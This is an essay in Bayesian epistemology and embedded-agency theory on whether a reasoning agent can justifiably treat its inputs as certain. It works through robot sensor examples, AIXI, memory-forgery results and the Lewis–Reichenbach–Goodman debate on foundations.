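# Cartesian agents and certain inputs: can a reasoning system justify treating any signal as infallible?

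## What a Cartesian agent takes for granted

A Cartesian agent is a reasoning system modeled as separate from its environment, connected to it only by the inputs it receives and the outputs it sends back. The name alludes to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and matter are distinct substances and who looked for the foundation of knowledge in what a thinker cannot doubt. The modern term reflects both ideas, since the agent is separate from the world it reasons about and takes as settled which inputs it has received.

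Standard theories of learning and rational choice assume Cartesian agents, mostly without comment. Physical reasoners such as people and robots get their inputs through eyes, lenses, nerves and wires, any of which can fail. What could justify a theory in treating an input as beyond doubt? Making this question clear takes a little probability theory.

### Credence and conditionalization

Beliefs vary in strength. Most people are surer that they are alive than that it will rain tomorrow. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures this strength, so someone who is 80% confident in a claim has credence 0.8 in it. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how credences should fit together and how they should change as evidence comes in.

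Most Bayesians accept two core rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The rule for credences at a single time is probabilism. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must hold, the credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true.

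A robot moves along a corridor with a sensor on its front. The sensor signals "obstacle" with probability 0.9 when there is an obstacle ahead and with probability 0.1 when there is none. Engineers call such a set of probabilities a sensor model. Obstacles are fairly rare, and before any reading the robot has credence 0.1 that there is one ahead. These numbers fix its credence in each of the four combinations of obstacle or no obstacle with signal or no signal.

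| | Sensor signals | Sensor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| No obstacle | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When an agent receives evidence E and no other evidence, its new credence in a claim should equal its old credence in that claim given E. The agent sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences so that they sum to 1 again. It uses the same factor for all of them because E is true in every remaining possibility, so E alone gives no reason to favour one over another. If the agent was twice as confident in one of them as in another, it should stay twice as confident.

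If the sensor signals and the robot conditionalizes on the proposition "the sensor signalled", the right-hand column drops to zero. The two entries in the left-hand column are both 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.18, gives 0.5. The robot therefore ends up with credence 0.5 in an obstacle, even though the sensor is right nine times in ten, because clear stretches of corridor are so common that false alarms are as frequent as true ones.

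If the same signal instead leads the robot to conditionalize on "there is an obstacle", the bottom row drops to zero, the top row rescales to 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot's credence in an obstacle becomes 1.

Neither calculation contains a mistake, but the second robot's result is much worse. Over 1,000 stretches of corridor with these frequencies, the sensor signals at 90 of the 100 that contain an obstacle and at 90 of the 900 that are clear. The second robot would therefore be certain of an obstacle 180 times and wrong 90 times. Under a simple principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to connect belief with action, an agent with credence 0.5 in a claim may pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and an agent with credence 1 may pay the full $100. If each robot bought a ticket on an obstacle at every signal at these prices, the first would spend $9,000 and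 collect $9,000, while the second would spend $18,000 and collect $9,000.

The two robots differ only in the proposition each one feeds into the rule, and the rule doesn't determine which proposition to use. Conditionalization starts with E already given. The agent physically receives a signal, such as a voltage on a wire in a robot or a nerve firing in an animal. A voltage is neither true nor false, so someone or something has to pair it with an observation proposition, the statement the agent becomes certain of when the signal arrives. The robot's designer does this when writing the software.

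"The sensor signalled" is the better choice of the two. But it is still a claim about hardware, and it still ends up with credence 1, because conditionalization always raises the evidence E to credence 1. Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent agent may ever give credence 0 or 1 to a contingent claim, meaning one that could have turned out either true or false. "The sensor signalled" is contingent, so anyone who forbids extreme credences in such claims has to abandon conditionalization at the first observation, perhaps for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, under which evidence can shift credences without making anything certain.

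### Two machines and a boundary

Cartesian agents have this kind of certainty built into their design. Arbital's online article *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version as two Turing machines (idealized computers with unlimited memory), one for the agent and one for the environment. The environment machine computes the agent's sensory information and sends it to the agent machine, which computes a motor output and sends it back. The Cartesian boundary is the line that these messages cross.

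In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can rule games out as the pixels come in. He does not have to think about himself, since he is not in the game. We can add that he does not have to wonder whether the pixels he sees are the ones the screen displayed.

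Two mathematical theories take this arrangement to its extreme. The first, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff put forward in the 1960s, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence, given the symbols so far. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the symbols arrive, the method deletes every program whose output doesn't match them. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next. This is conditionalization again, with programs as the possibilities. No real computer can carry it out in full, so the theory serves as an ideal.

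Suppose the robot records 1 for a signal and 0 for silence, and its first four readings are 0, 0, 1, 0. The third reading permanently rules out a program that prints four zeros. A program that simulates an empty corridor and a faulty sensor that produces a spurious 1 at the third step can remain possible. But any program that prints 0 in third place is ruled out, because the method doesn't consider that the agent may have misread its own input. The method therefore allows for many kinds of error between the world and the input, but assumes that the agent always reads the input correctly.

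AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, adds action to this scheme. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. To choose its next action it considers the programs that might be its environment, weighted by length as before. It works out the total reward to expect up to some final step *m*, on the assumption that it will also choose well at every later step, and takes the action with the highest total. The past enters through a condition on which programs count:

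U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here U is a universal computer and q is a candidate program. When U runs q on the sequence of actions, it must output exactly the sequence of observations and rewards. Up to the present step, these are the ones AIXI has already received. After that, the formula ranges over the possible continuations. A program that gets even one past observation wrong gets zero weight, however short it is and however well it fits the rest.

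AIXI therefore takes for granted its history, the ordered sequence of its actions, observations and rewards. It does not assume that an observation resembles anything in the environment. Rewards are a special case because AIXI adds up the reward numbers themselves, so a reward counts in full even if a fault in the environment produced it. According to Arbital, in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, the term "Cartesian agent" is usually associated with agents of this type, which optimize a reward signal or some other function of their sensory data.

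### Agents made of the same matter as their surroundings

Nobody is literally a Cartesian agent. Humans are made of the same kind of atoms as the world around them. Arbital points out that eating a certain mushroom can change how a person thinks, and that an anvil dropped on someone's own head destroys the brain that would have received any further inputs, rather than just giving it an input of pain or "anvilness". The two-machine model cannot represent either event, because the environment machine affects the agent machine only by sending it sensory information.

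Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. Embedded agents like Emmy lack well-defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to everything around them.

Much of the trouble that Demski and Garrabrant find with ordinary Bayesian reasoning comes from Emmy's size, and she would have it even if her senses never failed. She cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her, so she cannot start with a full list of hypotheses and cross them off.

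The lack of clear channels is more relevant. On their account, it can arise, for example, because a large enough environment may contain other copies of the agent. If two corridors each contain a robot running the same software in the same state, "the sensor signalled" could refer to either robot's sensor, and nothing in the software determines which.

Because the robot is made of the same matter as its environment, it is also exposed to more ordinary faults. Dust can settle on its lens. Interference can put a voltage on the wire when the sensor has sent nothing. A stray particle can flip the bit of memory that records a reading, so that the stored history contains a 1 that the robot never received. Software written on the Cartesian model will still run on such a robot, and it will treat whatever the memory holds as the history. To reason about such faults, the robot would need bridge hypotheses,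 which are uncertain claims about which physical events correspond to its inputs.

It would be unfair to call the Cartesian model simply a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI both a foil and an inspiration. They think they understand how Alexei, their Cartesian agent, works, and they want to understand Emmy, their embedded agent, equally well. An idealization can ignore threats to the agent's own hardware, such as a falling anvil, and still be right about prediction. It is harder to tell whether it can also ignore doubt about inputs, and what would be lost by doing so.

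### Certain, infallible and irrevocable

When people say an agent "cannot doubt" an input, they may mean any of three properties. An agent is certain of a claim if it assigns it credence 1, whether or not the claim is true. It is infallible about a claim if it cannot believe the claim and be wrong. A credence is irrevocable if no further conditionalization can lower it.

An agent can be certain of something without being infallible about it. The robot that conditionalizes on "there is an obstacle" each time it receives a signal always assigns credence 1 to there being an obstacle, but it is wrong half the time.

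A system can be infallible about a claim without being certain of it. A robot that assigns any credence to the claim "this robot has a credence in something" thereby makes the claim true, so it cannot be wrong to believe it. A cautious designer might still set the robot's credence in the claim at 0.99. That credence could even fall, for example if the robot came to trust a manual according to which machines of its type have no credences.

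Setting a possibility's probability to zero is irrevocable because later updates only multiply that probability, and zero times any factor is zero. Suppose that after the first signal the sensor falls silent, and that its errors are independent from one reading to the next. The robot that conditionalized on "the sensor signalled" goes from credence 0.5 in an obstacle to 0.1 after one silent reading and to about 0.012 after two. The robot that conditionalized on "there is an obstacle" stays at 1 however many silent readings follow, even though there may well be no obstacle.

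Giving this second robot "there is no obstacle" as its next observation proposition would not correct it. The update would set the probability of every remaining possibility to zero, and no factor can make a list of zeros sum to 1, so the rule produces no result.

Certainty is therefore irrevocable for an agent that updates by conditionalization. A credence of 1 may fall if an engineer wipes the robot's memory or its software switches to another way of updating, but neither of those is conditionalization.

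A credence can be irrevocable without being certain. Suppose the robot has credence 0.3 that its casing is green. Its only sensor points forward down the corridor, and the colour of the casing makes no difference to how probable any signal is. No reading it can receive will lower the 0.3, so that credence is irrevocable for this robot.

A Cartesian model makes the agent certain of its inputs by construction, and that certainty is irrevocable. This doesn't make the inputs infallible, because updating zeroes the possibilities that conflict with an observation proposition and rescales the rest in the same way whether the proposition is true or false. The difference is easy to miss inside the model because AIXI's history is simply whatever crossed the boundary, with no second record that could conflict with it. On a physical machine, a voltage and the bit in memory can disagree.

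### What remains to be justified

Justifying certainty in an input requires showing either that the agent cannot be wrong about the observation proposition or that being certain of it is a good policy even though the agent can be wrong. The robot's designer might reply that the arithmetic has to start somewhere, but that is only a reason to choose some observation proposition, not to think the chosen one is true. The robot that stays certain of its obstacle through a million readings that detect nothing also has a starting point, so having one does not justify certainty.

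A separate question is whether every reasonable agent must have a Cartesian part, meaning a component that acts on its inputs without representing that they might be mistaken. A simple thermostat is entirely Cartesian. A robot could include a module that checks its sensor for faults, but that module has inputs of its own, and so would a further module that checked the first. If the robot is ever to turn its wheels, it seems that some component must use what it receives without a further check. This does not establish that the inputs are certain, because an unavoidable component can still be wrong, and one that merely reacts to a voltage may have no credences at all, let alone credences of 1.

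Both questions depend on what the input is supposed to be true about. A designer can stipulate that a 1 in the robot's input register is always correct, but the false alarms show that it isn't always correct about the obstacle. It may not always be correct about the sensor either, because the wire may have carried a voltage that the sensor never produced. Nobody can judge whether the stipulation is reasonable until it specifies what the 1 is correct about, and the candidates lie along the physical chain from the corridor to the robot's memory.

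## Which event in the chain from world to memory could an input be certain about?

A person walks down the robot's corridor and sees a cardboard box. Light from the box enters her eye, where receptor cells in the retina respond to it. Other retinal cells combine these responses and send the result along the optic nerve. The visual cortex processes what it receives and sends signals to other areas of the brain, and some of these leave a lasting trace in memory.

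An observation proposition could describe any event in this chain. One way to check whether an agent could be infallible about an event is to hold everything after it fixed and ask whether the event could have been different. If so, the agent's brain could have ended up in the same state, with the same belief, even though the belief was false.

### From the box to the memory of it

"There is a box ahead" fails this check because a good painting of a box, or a mirror reflecting a box behind her, can send the same light to her eye.

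She might fall back on the claim that yellow light of a single wavelength is reaching her eye. But a mixture of red and green light can affect the eye's colour receptors in the same way, which is how a television screen shows yellow. Even the claim that some light arrived can be false, because the pigment in a receptor occasionally reacts to heat alone, and the cell then responds as it would to light.

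The truth of a claim about the receptors doesn't depend on what set them off. But the human retina has around 100 million receptors and the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to summarize. Much of what it sends on concerns differences between neighbouring receptors, or between receptors tuned to different colours. Many patterns of receptor activity produce the same summary, so a person could be wrong about which of them occurred.

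She could be wrong about the summary too. Surgeons have placed electrodes on the optic nerves of blind patients, and small currents make the patients see spots of light although the retina has sent nothing. The same problem arises if the proposition is that the visual cortex detected an edge at a particular place. Brain areas further along receive only the message. A current applied to the connecting fibres could in principle deliver the same message when the visual cortex had sent none, a kind of forgery that security engineers call spoofing.

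That leaves the claim that an "edge" message arrived, whatever its origin. Spoofing cannot make this claim false. But the brain uses the message through the activity it leaves behind, and random firing could produce the same activity without any message. A claim about the stored trace has a similar weakness, because recalling the box means reading the trace, and misreading one trace can give the same result as correctly reading another.

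At every link, the belief and the event it describes are separate physical states, and the belief can occur without the event. A belief that described the very state it consists in would avoid this problem, but "I am in whatever state I am in" rules out no possibilities. Some philosophers hold that awareness of one's own experience avoids the problem and is still informative.

### The same chain with numbers

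The robot's sensor shines infrared light down the corridor, measures what comes back, and sends a 1 for a signal or a 0 for no signal. A shiny floor can reflect as much light as a box. Sunlight can supply infrared that the sensor never emitted, and an overheated detector can produce a current in the dark. The sensor model accounts for these cases by assigning a 0.1 probability to a signal when there is no obstacle.

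Two faults can also occur after the sensor. A cable carries the bit to a register, a small store for the latest reading, and flips 1% of the bits it carries. The software then copies the register into memory, and one copy in a thousand is wrong.

Over a million stretches of corridor, the sensor sends 180,000 ones and 820,000 zeros. The cable turns 1,800 of the ones into zeros and 8,200 of the zeros into ones, so 186,400 ones reach the register and 8,200 of them are false. The cable gets one bit in a hundred wrong, but about one in 23 of the ones that arrive is false because the sensor sends far more zeros than ones. The copying fault adds about 800 more false ones.

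The designer could pair a 1 in memory with any of four observation propositions.

| Observation proposition | How often it is true when the memory holds a 1 | Credence in an obstacle after conditionalizing on it |
|---|---|---|
| There is an obstacle | 47.7% | 1 |
| The sensor sent a 1 | 95.2% | 0.5 |
| A 1 reached the register | 99.6% | 0.479 |
| The memory holds a 1 | 100% | 0.477 |

The last row is 100% by construction, because the table covers only occasions when the memory holds a 1. If the software sometimes misread its own memory, that figure would fall too.

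Each step down the table removes a source of error but also removes content. The robot can decide to stop based on "There is an obstacle" alone. To infer anything about the corridor from "The memory holds a 1", it needs a model that covers the cable and the copying as well as the sensor. An obstacle is present on 47.7% of these occasions, so the higher credences in the rows above were overconfident, and the robot loses no confidence it was entitled to.

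The longer sensor model can be wrong too. If the cable actually flips 10% of bits, the credence in an obstacle should be about a third. But the robot can be uncertain about the cable's error rate and revise its estimate as it gathers evidence, whereas it can never revise an observation proposition. Retreating inward therefore moves the risk of error to a claim the robot can revise, which seems a better reason to retreat than the hope of reaching something infallible.

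### An imagined retreat

*Radical Probabilism* (Abram Demski, 2020) presents the retreat as a dialogue. One speaker is a "dogmatic probabilist", who thinks every rational change of belief comes from conditionalizing on something certain. The other is a fictional version of Richard Jeffrey, who rejected that view. They discuss someone who sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. The Jeffrey character asks what she was certain of.

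The dogmatic probabilist first suggests that the observer can be certain of the experience of looking at the cloth. But she can't be completely sure it was cloth, so he narrows this to the experience of looking at whatever she was looking at, and then to the fact that she had some experience rather than none. The Jeffrey character objects that conditionalizing on so little could not explain why she is 80% confident that the cloth is red.

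The dogmatic probabilist therefore looks for something with more content and proposes the photons that hit her retinas, but she has no detailed knowledge of those. He then proposes the responses of the individual rods and cones, but the retina processes these before the brain gets them. The output of that processing doesn't work either, because the optic nerve is noisy and the visual cortex processes the signal again before the rest of the brain can use it. The Jeffrey character concludes that "nowhere is anything certain". He adds that if an observation were fully certain anywhere in the brain, the nerves carrying it onward would soon reduce its certainty to 99% or 90%.

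The dogmatic probabilist needs a proposition that is safe enough to be certain and rich enough to explain the 80%, and each of his proposals fails one of these requirements. The proposals about photons and rods also face the difficulty that most people who can see a red cloth have never heard of rods and cones, so they have no credences about them to update. A robot doesn't have this difficulty, because its designer can write the proposition into its software.

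The remark about nerves is less convincing. A noisy nerve changes signals, but it doesn't necessarily lower credences. If one brain area sends a signal and another receives a different one, the receiving area could still respond with certainty about what arrived. Noise undermines claims about earlier links, which defeats the proposals about photons, receptors and the retina, but it doesn't show that there is no event in the chain an input could be certain about.

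A commenter on the essay suggested treating as certain only that the inference algorithm had received a message, and letting the sensor model account for faults in the senses, nerves and memory. Demski objected that the agent's probabilities would then have to represent all those faults explicitly. The commenter thought this was only a difference of degree, requiring another channel or two in the model. The commenter is right about the robot's cable and copying fault, since each adds one number to the model. The objection is stronger for faults that nobody foresaw. If a technician swaps two cables and the model doesn't include that possibility, the robot cannot infer the swap, however strange its readings become.

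### No way back from credence 1

Conditionalization makes certainty irrevocable, so a designer can't accept as certain an observation proposition that is true 95.2% of the time and expect later evidence to correct the mistakes. The two-line proof assumes an agent with credences P, where P(H) = 1, who learns some E with P(E) > 0.

P(not-H) = 0, so P(not-H and E) = 0, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

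Therefore P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

*Bayesian defeat of certainties* (Michael Rescorla, 2024) opens with the same result. In its example, a scientist conditionalizes on the reported outcome of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported the measurement. If she updates only by the usual formula, she stays certain of an outcome that never happened.

The usual wording of the rule can hide this danger. The philosopher John Earman's version, which Rescorla (2016) quotes as representative, applies when "it is learned for sure that E", and people do not normally speak of learning something false. But the arithmetic is the same whether E is true or false, and Rescorla sees no principled reason to consider only agents who conditionalize on truths.

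Many statisticians try to avoid such traps by following Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A prior that obeys the rule is not enough, because a single update raises the robot's credence that its sensor signalled from 0.18, which the rule permits, to 1.

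Suppose that the register is stuck and holds a 1 whatever the cable delivers. The cable and the copying work perfectly this time, and the fault is independent of whether there is an obstacle. The robot takes three readings of the same stretch of corridor, with independent sensor errors, and the register holds a 1 each time. The designer has paired a 1 with "the sensor sent a 1", so each update multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds rise from 1:9 to 81:1, and the robot's credence in an obstacle reaches 0.988.

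A technician now tells the robot that the register was stuck throughout. The three ones therefore carry no information about the corridor, and the credence should return to 0.1. But it stays at 0.988, because the robot is certain that the sensor sent three ones, and a stuck register is compatible with that. The technician's report contradicts nothing the robot believes, so the software doesn't produce an error.

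Another robot conditionalizes on "the register held a 1" and gives a small prior probability to the register being stuck. When it receives the same report, its credence in an obstacle falls to exactly 0.1, because a stuck register would have held a 1 with or without an obstacle. But this robot would be just as unable to correct its credence if the register had held zeros and the software had miscopied them into memory as ones.

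The proof assumes that P(E) is greater than 0, and Rescorla tries to avoid its conclusion by considering the case where P(E) is 0. Science often needs credences conditional on events of probability 0. For example, an asteroid's exact velocity is one of a continuum of values, and an astronomer's prior can give each of them probability 0. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov developed a theory of conditional probability that covers such events. An agent who uses it can lose a certainty by conditionalizing on something she was certain would not happen. The drawback is that her unconditional credences no longer determine what she should believe after such an event, so the theory has to specify her conditional credences separately.

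This would help the first robot only if the technician said, "Your sensor did not send those ones." The robot gave a stuck register a positive probability, so it still updates by the ordinary formula when it hears about the register. Jeffrey's own rule doesn't help either. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quitting Certainties* points out, the rule lets an agent update without becoming certain of anything new, but it cannot lower a certainty the agent already has.

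### Memory as another channel

When the person in the corridor recalls the box a year later, her earlier brain sends a signal to her present brain, and the memory trace is the cable that carries it. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, an online essay about such puzzles, treats the beliefs of a past self as "just another source of information".

Conditionalization does not allow for faults in memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives William Talbott's example of Bill, who is certain one evening that he is having spaghetti for dinner but has forgotten a year later. Under conditionalization he should still be certain that he ate spaghetti that evening, although nobody would call him unreasonable for having no idea.

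Frank Arntzenius (2003) devised a case in which the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route there. If it lands heads, she goes by the Mountains and remembers doing so. If it lands tails, she goes by the Sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false one of the Mountains. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, and she walks through the Mountains, certain that she is there. When she arrives, her credence that she came by the Mountains drops to 0.5, even though her memory of the journey is accurate.

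The drop in her credence from 1 to 0.5 makes sense if her memory is a sensor. It signals "Mountains" with probability 1 whether she came by the Mountains or by the Sea, so the signal is no evidence about her route, and her credence should be the coin's 0.5. But a credence of 1 can never drop under conditionalization, so the mere possibility of tampering was enough to create a conflict.

Not everyone accepts that she should rely only on what she has now. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses the case to ask whether beliefs should fit one's present evidence or whether earlier evidence matters too. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) argues that an agent's present state does not determine what evidence she has. He thinks facts about the past, such as his knowledge that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, can sometimes be retained as evidence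 without being inferred from how things seem now. On a view like this, two travellers in the same present state could have different evidence because they took different routes.

This might settle which traveller knows more, but it helps a designer little. Two robots with the same software and memory contents will compute the same credences, even if one memory is accurate and the other is forged.

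In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring examined whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could detect the forgery. They considered idealized agents similar to AIXI, with unlimited computing power. In their model, the environment's output at each step becomes the agent's entire memory. The agent still has one way to check that memory. If it chooses its actions by a fixed rule, it can work out what it would have done after each recorded observation, and a recorded action that doesn't match proves that the record is false.

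An environment can get round this check by letting the agent act for some number of steps, deleting the later half of them from the record, changing the last remaining observation, and letting the agent carry on from there. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have chosen, so the check finds nothing, and the number of undetected changes grows in proportion to elapsed time. A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue that even with a clock, some environments can deceive a reward-seeking agent without limit, because its behaviour eventually becomes predictable enough to forge. They argue that an agent that acts to learn as much as possible stays unpredictable, and that an environment can deceive it only finitely often.

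Orseau and Ring also prove that when the environment can rewrite memory, an agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule can do worse than one that acts at random. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards the agent only when it does something other than what it did at the second step. An agent with a fixed rule always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions by coin toss gets it half the time. Orseau and Ring conclude that even the best agent designed to allow for altered memory must make some of its choices at random.

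### Starting again from the original prior

If old certainties cause the trouble, an agent could stop carrying them forward. It would keep its original prior, the credences it had before any evidence, and work out its current credences afresh each time:

credence in H now = original prior credence in H, given all the evidence the agent has now

Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* traces versions of this proposal back to the 1950s. Philosophers disagree about what the original prior, or "ur-prior", is. Some take it to be the credences the agent actually began with, others the credences it should have if it had no evidence, and others the agent's standards for judging evidence.

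The robot was certain its sensor had sent three ones. When it learns about the stuck register, its software can remove those three statements from its present evidence and recalculate from its original credence of 0.1 in an obstacle. Its credence returns to 0.1, and the earlier 0.988 does not affect the result.

The same procedure also corrects mistakes in the updating itself, an advantage Meacham discusses. Suppose the sensor and register work properly, but after the first signal a software error gives the robot credence 0.7 in an obstacle when it should have 0.5. If the robot then conditionalizes this mistaken credence on a second signal, it ends up at about 0.95. If it instead conditionalizes its original prior on both signals, it reaches the correct 0.9.

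*Quitting Certainties* (Titelbaum 2013) develops a related framework for agents who lose certainties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his rule, if two possibilities are both compatible with everything the agent is certain of at each of two times, the ratio between the agent's credences in them should be the same at both times. In the Shangri-La case, the traveller gains certainties when she sees the coin and loses them when she arrives, so she returns to her initial credence of 0.5.

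The Encyclopedia also notes the objection that the rule does not specify how an agent's certainties ought to change. This matters for the robot because "the register was stuck" does not contradict "the sensor sent a 1", so the robot needs a further procedure to decide that it should drop the second statement. If that procedure never runs, the robot starts again from 0.1, conditionalizes on the same three false statements and returns to 0.988.

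A robot could avoid choosing which statements to trust by conditioning only on what its memory contains now, however it came to be there. Orseau and Ring work out a version of this for an agent that doesn't even know how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, the probability of being in memory state m is

ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ γ_t, where the inner sum covers the times t at which environment q produces m.

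Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, γ_t is a weight that favours earlier times, and Γ is the sum of those time weights. An environment that always produces m contributes its full prior weight, while one that produces m only once contributes a small fraction of it. Each environment's share of the total is its probability given the present memory. Actions complicate the calculation, because the agent would have to infer what it did and cannot trust its memory as a record of the past. Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions it might have taken, and they suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

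This agent can doubt everything its memory implies about the past, but it still takes for granted that its memory is now in state m. In *A modesty proposal*, Carr (2019) distinguishes uncertainty about what one's evidence is from uncertainty about which original priors are rational and uncertainty about how to update. She also observes that an agent's rationality depends on the state of its hardware. In her example, a reliable friend tells Jane that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea with "agnosticillin", a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence and that nobody can detect by introspection. Jane's tea was harmless and her credences are rational, but she cannot tell.

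The repair depends on hardware in the same way. Orseau and Ring assume that the environment can alter the agent's memory but not its code, and they note that an agent with altered code could no longer check its recorded actions by asking what it would have done. The original prior also has to be stored somewhere. If a fault changes the robot's stored prior from 0.1 to 0.9, a single genuine signal will raise its credence in an obstacle to 0.988 instead of the correct 0.5, and the robot will repeat the mistake each time it starts again from that prior.

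## Is an agent's own experience an exception?

The woman in the corridor could be wrong about the box, the light and her own retina. It is harder to see how she could be wrong that she *seems* to see a box. Even if a mirror, an electrode or a dream had produced the impression, she would still have seemed to see one. Many philosophers have concluded that a reasoner's own experience is the one input it can safely treat as certain.

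### Descartes on seeming to see

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes supposes that he may be dreaming, or that a powerful deceiver has given him a defective mind. He finds that he cannot doubt his own existence, because he must exist to be deceived. The light, noise and heat around him may be unreal, but he writes that "I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed" and that this cannot be false.

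The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* argues that the passage claims less than it appears to. On Descartes's theory, a judgement requires both a perception and an act of will that assents to it. Seeming to see a box is only the perception, so nobody has yet asserted anything that could be false. Much the same is true of the voltage on the robot's wire.

Descartes thought that people can go wrong once they make a judgement. He wrote that they often make mistakes even about pain, because they confuse the sensation with a vague belief about something in the part that hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a speckled hen. Someone who judges that she seems to see a hen with two speckles will probably be right, but she may well be wrong if she judges that she seems to see one with exactly 247. Both judgements are about how things seem, but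 two speckles are easier to keep clearly in mind.

Even "I exist" is certain for Descartes only while he attends to it. When his attention moves on, he can wonder whether his mind is so defective that it goes wrong about the most obvious things. Conditionalization, by contrast, produces certainty that is permanent, whether or not the agent ever thinks about the claim again.

It is still hard to imagine anyone being wrong in thinking "I am thinking". Bertrand Russell objected that "I" goes beyond the evidence, and that Descartes could conclude only that there are thoughts. But neither claim would help the woman decide whether to walk round the box, since both are true whatever she seems to see. For her experience to serve as an input, she needs to be certain of something more specific.

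### Lewis's argument that something must be certain

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that there can be no evidence unless some inputs are certain. In his words, "if anything is to be probable, something must be certain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* traces this argument through his books of 1929 and 1946. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A claim is never probable in itself, only probable in relation to some evidence.
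2. Evidence supports a claim only if there is reason to accept the evidence. "If the sensor signalled, there may well be an obstacle" gives the robot no reason to slow down until it has reason to think the sensor did signal.
3. Evidence that is only probable needs further evidence to make it probable.
4. If that series never ended, none of the claims in it would have any genuine probability.
5. Every chain of evidence must therefore end in something certain.

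Lewis thought that claims about physical objects or the past could never be certain. That left what he called the given, which is whatever remains of a perception after we remove everything that could conceivably be mistaken. Gift (1960), in *Sense, Certainty and Signaling*, uses one of his examples. "There is a flight of granite steps before me" commits the speaker to the existence of some steps. "I see what looks like granite steps before me" describes only the experience, so it makes no prediction that a stubbed toe or a missing step could refute. Lewis held that a person could make such a report falsely only by lying. He also held that the present impression of remembering the past is given, though the past itself is not.

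Chisholm's *The Myth of the Given* separates two claims. The first is that knowledge is like a building whose parts support each other but which as a whole rests on a foundation. The second is that appearances make up at least part of that foundation. The regress argument supports only the first claim. Lewis relied on reflection for the second, because he thought that anyone who attends to her own experience will find a sensory character that she cannot be mistaken about.

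A Bayesian might reject the argument's first premise. The robot had credence 0.1 in an obstacle before its first reading, and it did not derive that number from anything certain. Lewis could answer that 0.1 is just a guess unless something justifies it, such as a record of earlier corridors, and that trusting the record would need justification too. So priors show that an agent can have probabilities without certainties, but they leave open whether those probabilities are reasonable, which was Lewis's concern.

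### Reichenbach and Goodman reply

Lewis defended his view against two critics, Hans Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman, in a symposium published in 1952. Reichenbach mainly attacked the idea that an endless series of merely probable claims destroys probability.

Lewis had supported that idea with some arithmetic. Suppose each claim in a series has probability 0.9 if the next one is true. Multiplying 0.9 by itself for every step gives 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty, and the product shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. Reichenbach pointed out that this leaves something out. A claim can be true even when the evidence for it is false, so the full formula has two terms:

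P(A) = P(A | B) · P(B) + P(A | not-B) · P(not-B)

Suppose each claim in a series has probability 0.9 if the next is true and 0.3 if it is false. With ten steps, the first claim has a probability of about 0.752 if the last claim is certainly true, and about 0.745 if it is certainly false. As the series gets longer, both figures approach 0.75, so the last claim's effect on the first shrinks, and it vanishes in an endless series.

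Lewis doubted that such a series could converge to anything but zero, and Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without answering him. In *Probability without certainty*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) conclude that Reichenbach's position is the general one, though Lewis's reasoning suits some cases. For example, Lewis's multiplication is correct if each claim has no chance of being true when the next is false.

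This settles the arithmetic, but I doubt it would have satisfied Lewis, and it shouldn't entirely satisfy anyone else. The calculation uses 0.9 and 0.3 at every step, with no account of where they came from. One could write an equally consistent set of probabilities for a corridor that doesn't exist. Lewis objected that Reichenbach's probabilities were supposed to support one another when none had any support of its own.

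Goodman's reply answers this better. He accepted that some statements must be credible without support from others, but saw no reason they had to be certain. The woman might start with credence 0.95 that she seems to see something brown, without inferring it from anything, and lower it later if it fits badly with her other beliefs. The regress then ends in a statement that can be wrong. Many later epistemologists adopted some version of this view, and Richard Jeffrey later rejected Lewis's dictum within probability theory itself.

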